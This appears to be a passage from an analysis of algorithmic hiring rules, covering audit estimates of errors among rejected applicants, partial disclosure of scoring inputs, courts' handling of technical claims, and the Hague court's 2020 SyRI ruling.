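The employer's trade-secret claim would also be weaker. The article argues that competitors should be able to improve on a rule that treats one group badly. Secrecy can protect a decision rule for longer than an ordinary invention, because competitors can take most products apart to see how they work, while each applicant sees only her own result. The employer could still use patents, copyright in its code, or confidentiality agreements with auditors.

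### Errors among people the firm never hired

The employer in this example knows from the audit how many qualified people it rejected. Normally it would see only how the people it accepted turned out. Among these, 75% of the men and 70% of the women are qualified, a small difference that gives little sign of the threefold gap among those it rejected.

To find the gap, the employer has to assess people it would otherwise reject. If it interviewed random samples of 50 rejected men and 50 rejected women, it would expect to find about two qualified men and five qualified women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large employer or a software vendor with many customers can assess a larger sample, but a firm that hires five bookkeepers a year cannot.

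Under the proposed test, firms would have to work with estimates, either from intensive reviews of some cases or from the data used to build the rule. If even these were missing, a marked difference in acceptance rates would create the presumption. The difference between 30% and 25% in this example might not count as marked.

Estimates also depend on who counts as qualified. If the employer relies on supervisors' ratings and the supervisors underrate women, some of the 30 rejected women will appear unqualified and be left out of the error profile. A firm can also improve the comparison between women and men without helping anyone, by rejecting another 20 qualified men. That would make its rule less accurate, which would presumably count against it under the proposed test, but the proposal gives no figure at which a moderate number of errors becomes a high one.

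### Guidance for applicants

If only regulators could see how many points a course earns, applicants such as Daniel would have less reason to take one. Confidential audits would produce none of the gain that openness produces in Wang and colleagues' model.

The employer can avoid some of this loss by deciding separately for each input whether to disclose it. It can publish the cut-off and the points for courses, and tell Daniel that his score is 40. He then knows that one course would bring him to 50, even though he has never heard about the terms. But if he also knows the points for years in the last job, he can work out that 20 of his points came from something the employer has not named. He might discover what it was by comparing résumés with other applicants.

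The paper acknowledges that a favoured group may be better equipped to game a published rule. It suggests giving the details to an oversight body where this is likely.

### Courts and technical claims

A judge applying the test must decide whether a rule could be more accurate, what that would cost, and whether applicants could game a particular input. The employer knows most about all three. An independent expert would need to understand both data science and hiring, and might depend on the employer for data and on the industry for work. The authors recognise that auditors, agencies and other intermediaries can be imperfect agents too, and they recommend considering who pays for an audit. Citron and Pasquale suggest neutral experts and court orders that keep technical details confidential.

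The presumption makes the judge's task easier, because an employer that cannot explain its errors loses, but it can also lead to wrong rulings. A small firm with a reasonable rule but poor records may have to disclose inputs that applicants will then game, while a large firm with a worse rule can keep it secret by paying for a convincing expert report.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from different public bodies to identify people to investigate for benefit, tax or other fraud. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used advanced techniques such as deep learning, and the court could not tell who was right because the state had not given it the information to check.

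The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because the use of the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. Without insight into the model, or other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it, the court could not conclude that the intrusion into people's lives was proportionate. It did not decide whether people would have gamed the indicators.

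The gaming argument is usually most plausible in fraud detection, where some of the people under scrutiny have something to hide, but even there it did not excuse the state from showing that its system was sound. The judgment's mention of other safeguards leaves room for an independent body to check a model without it being made public, which is close to what Cofone and Strandburg propose. A rejected job applicant could not rely on the judgment in the same way, because Article 8 primarily binds states. A legislature would have to impose a similar burden of proof on private employers.
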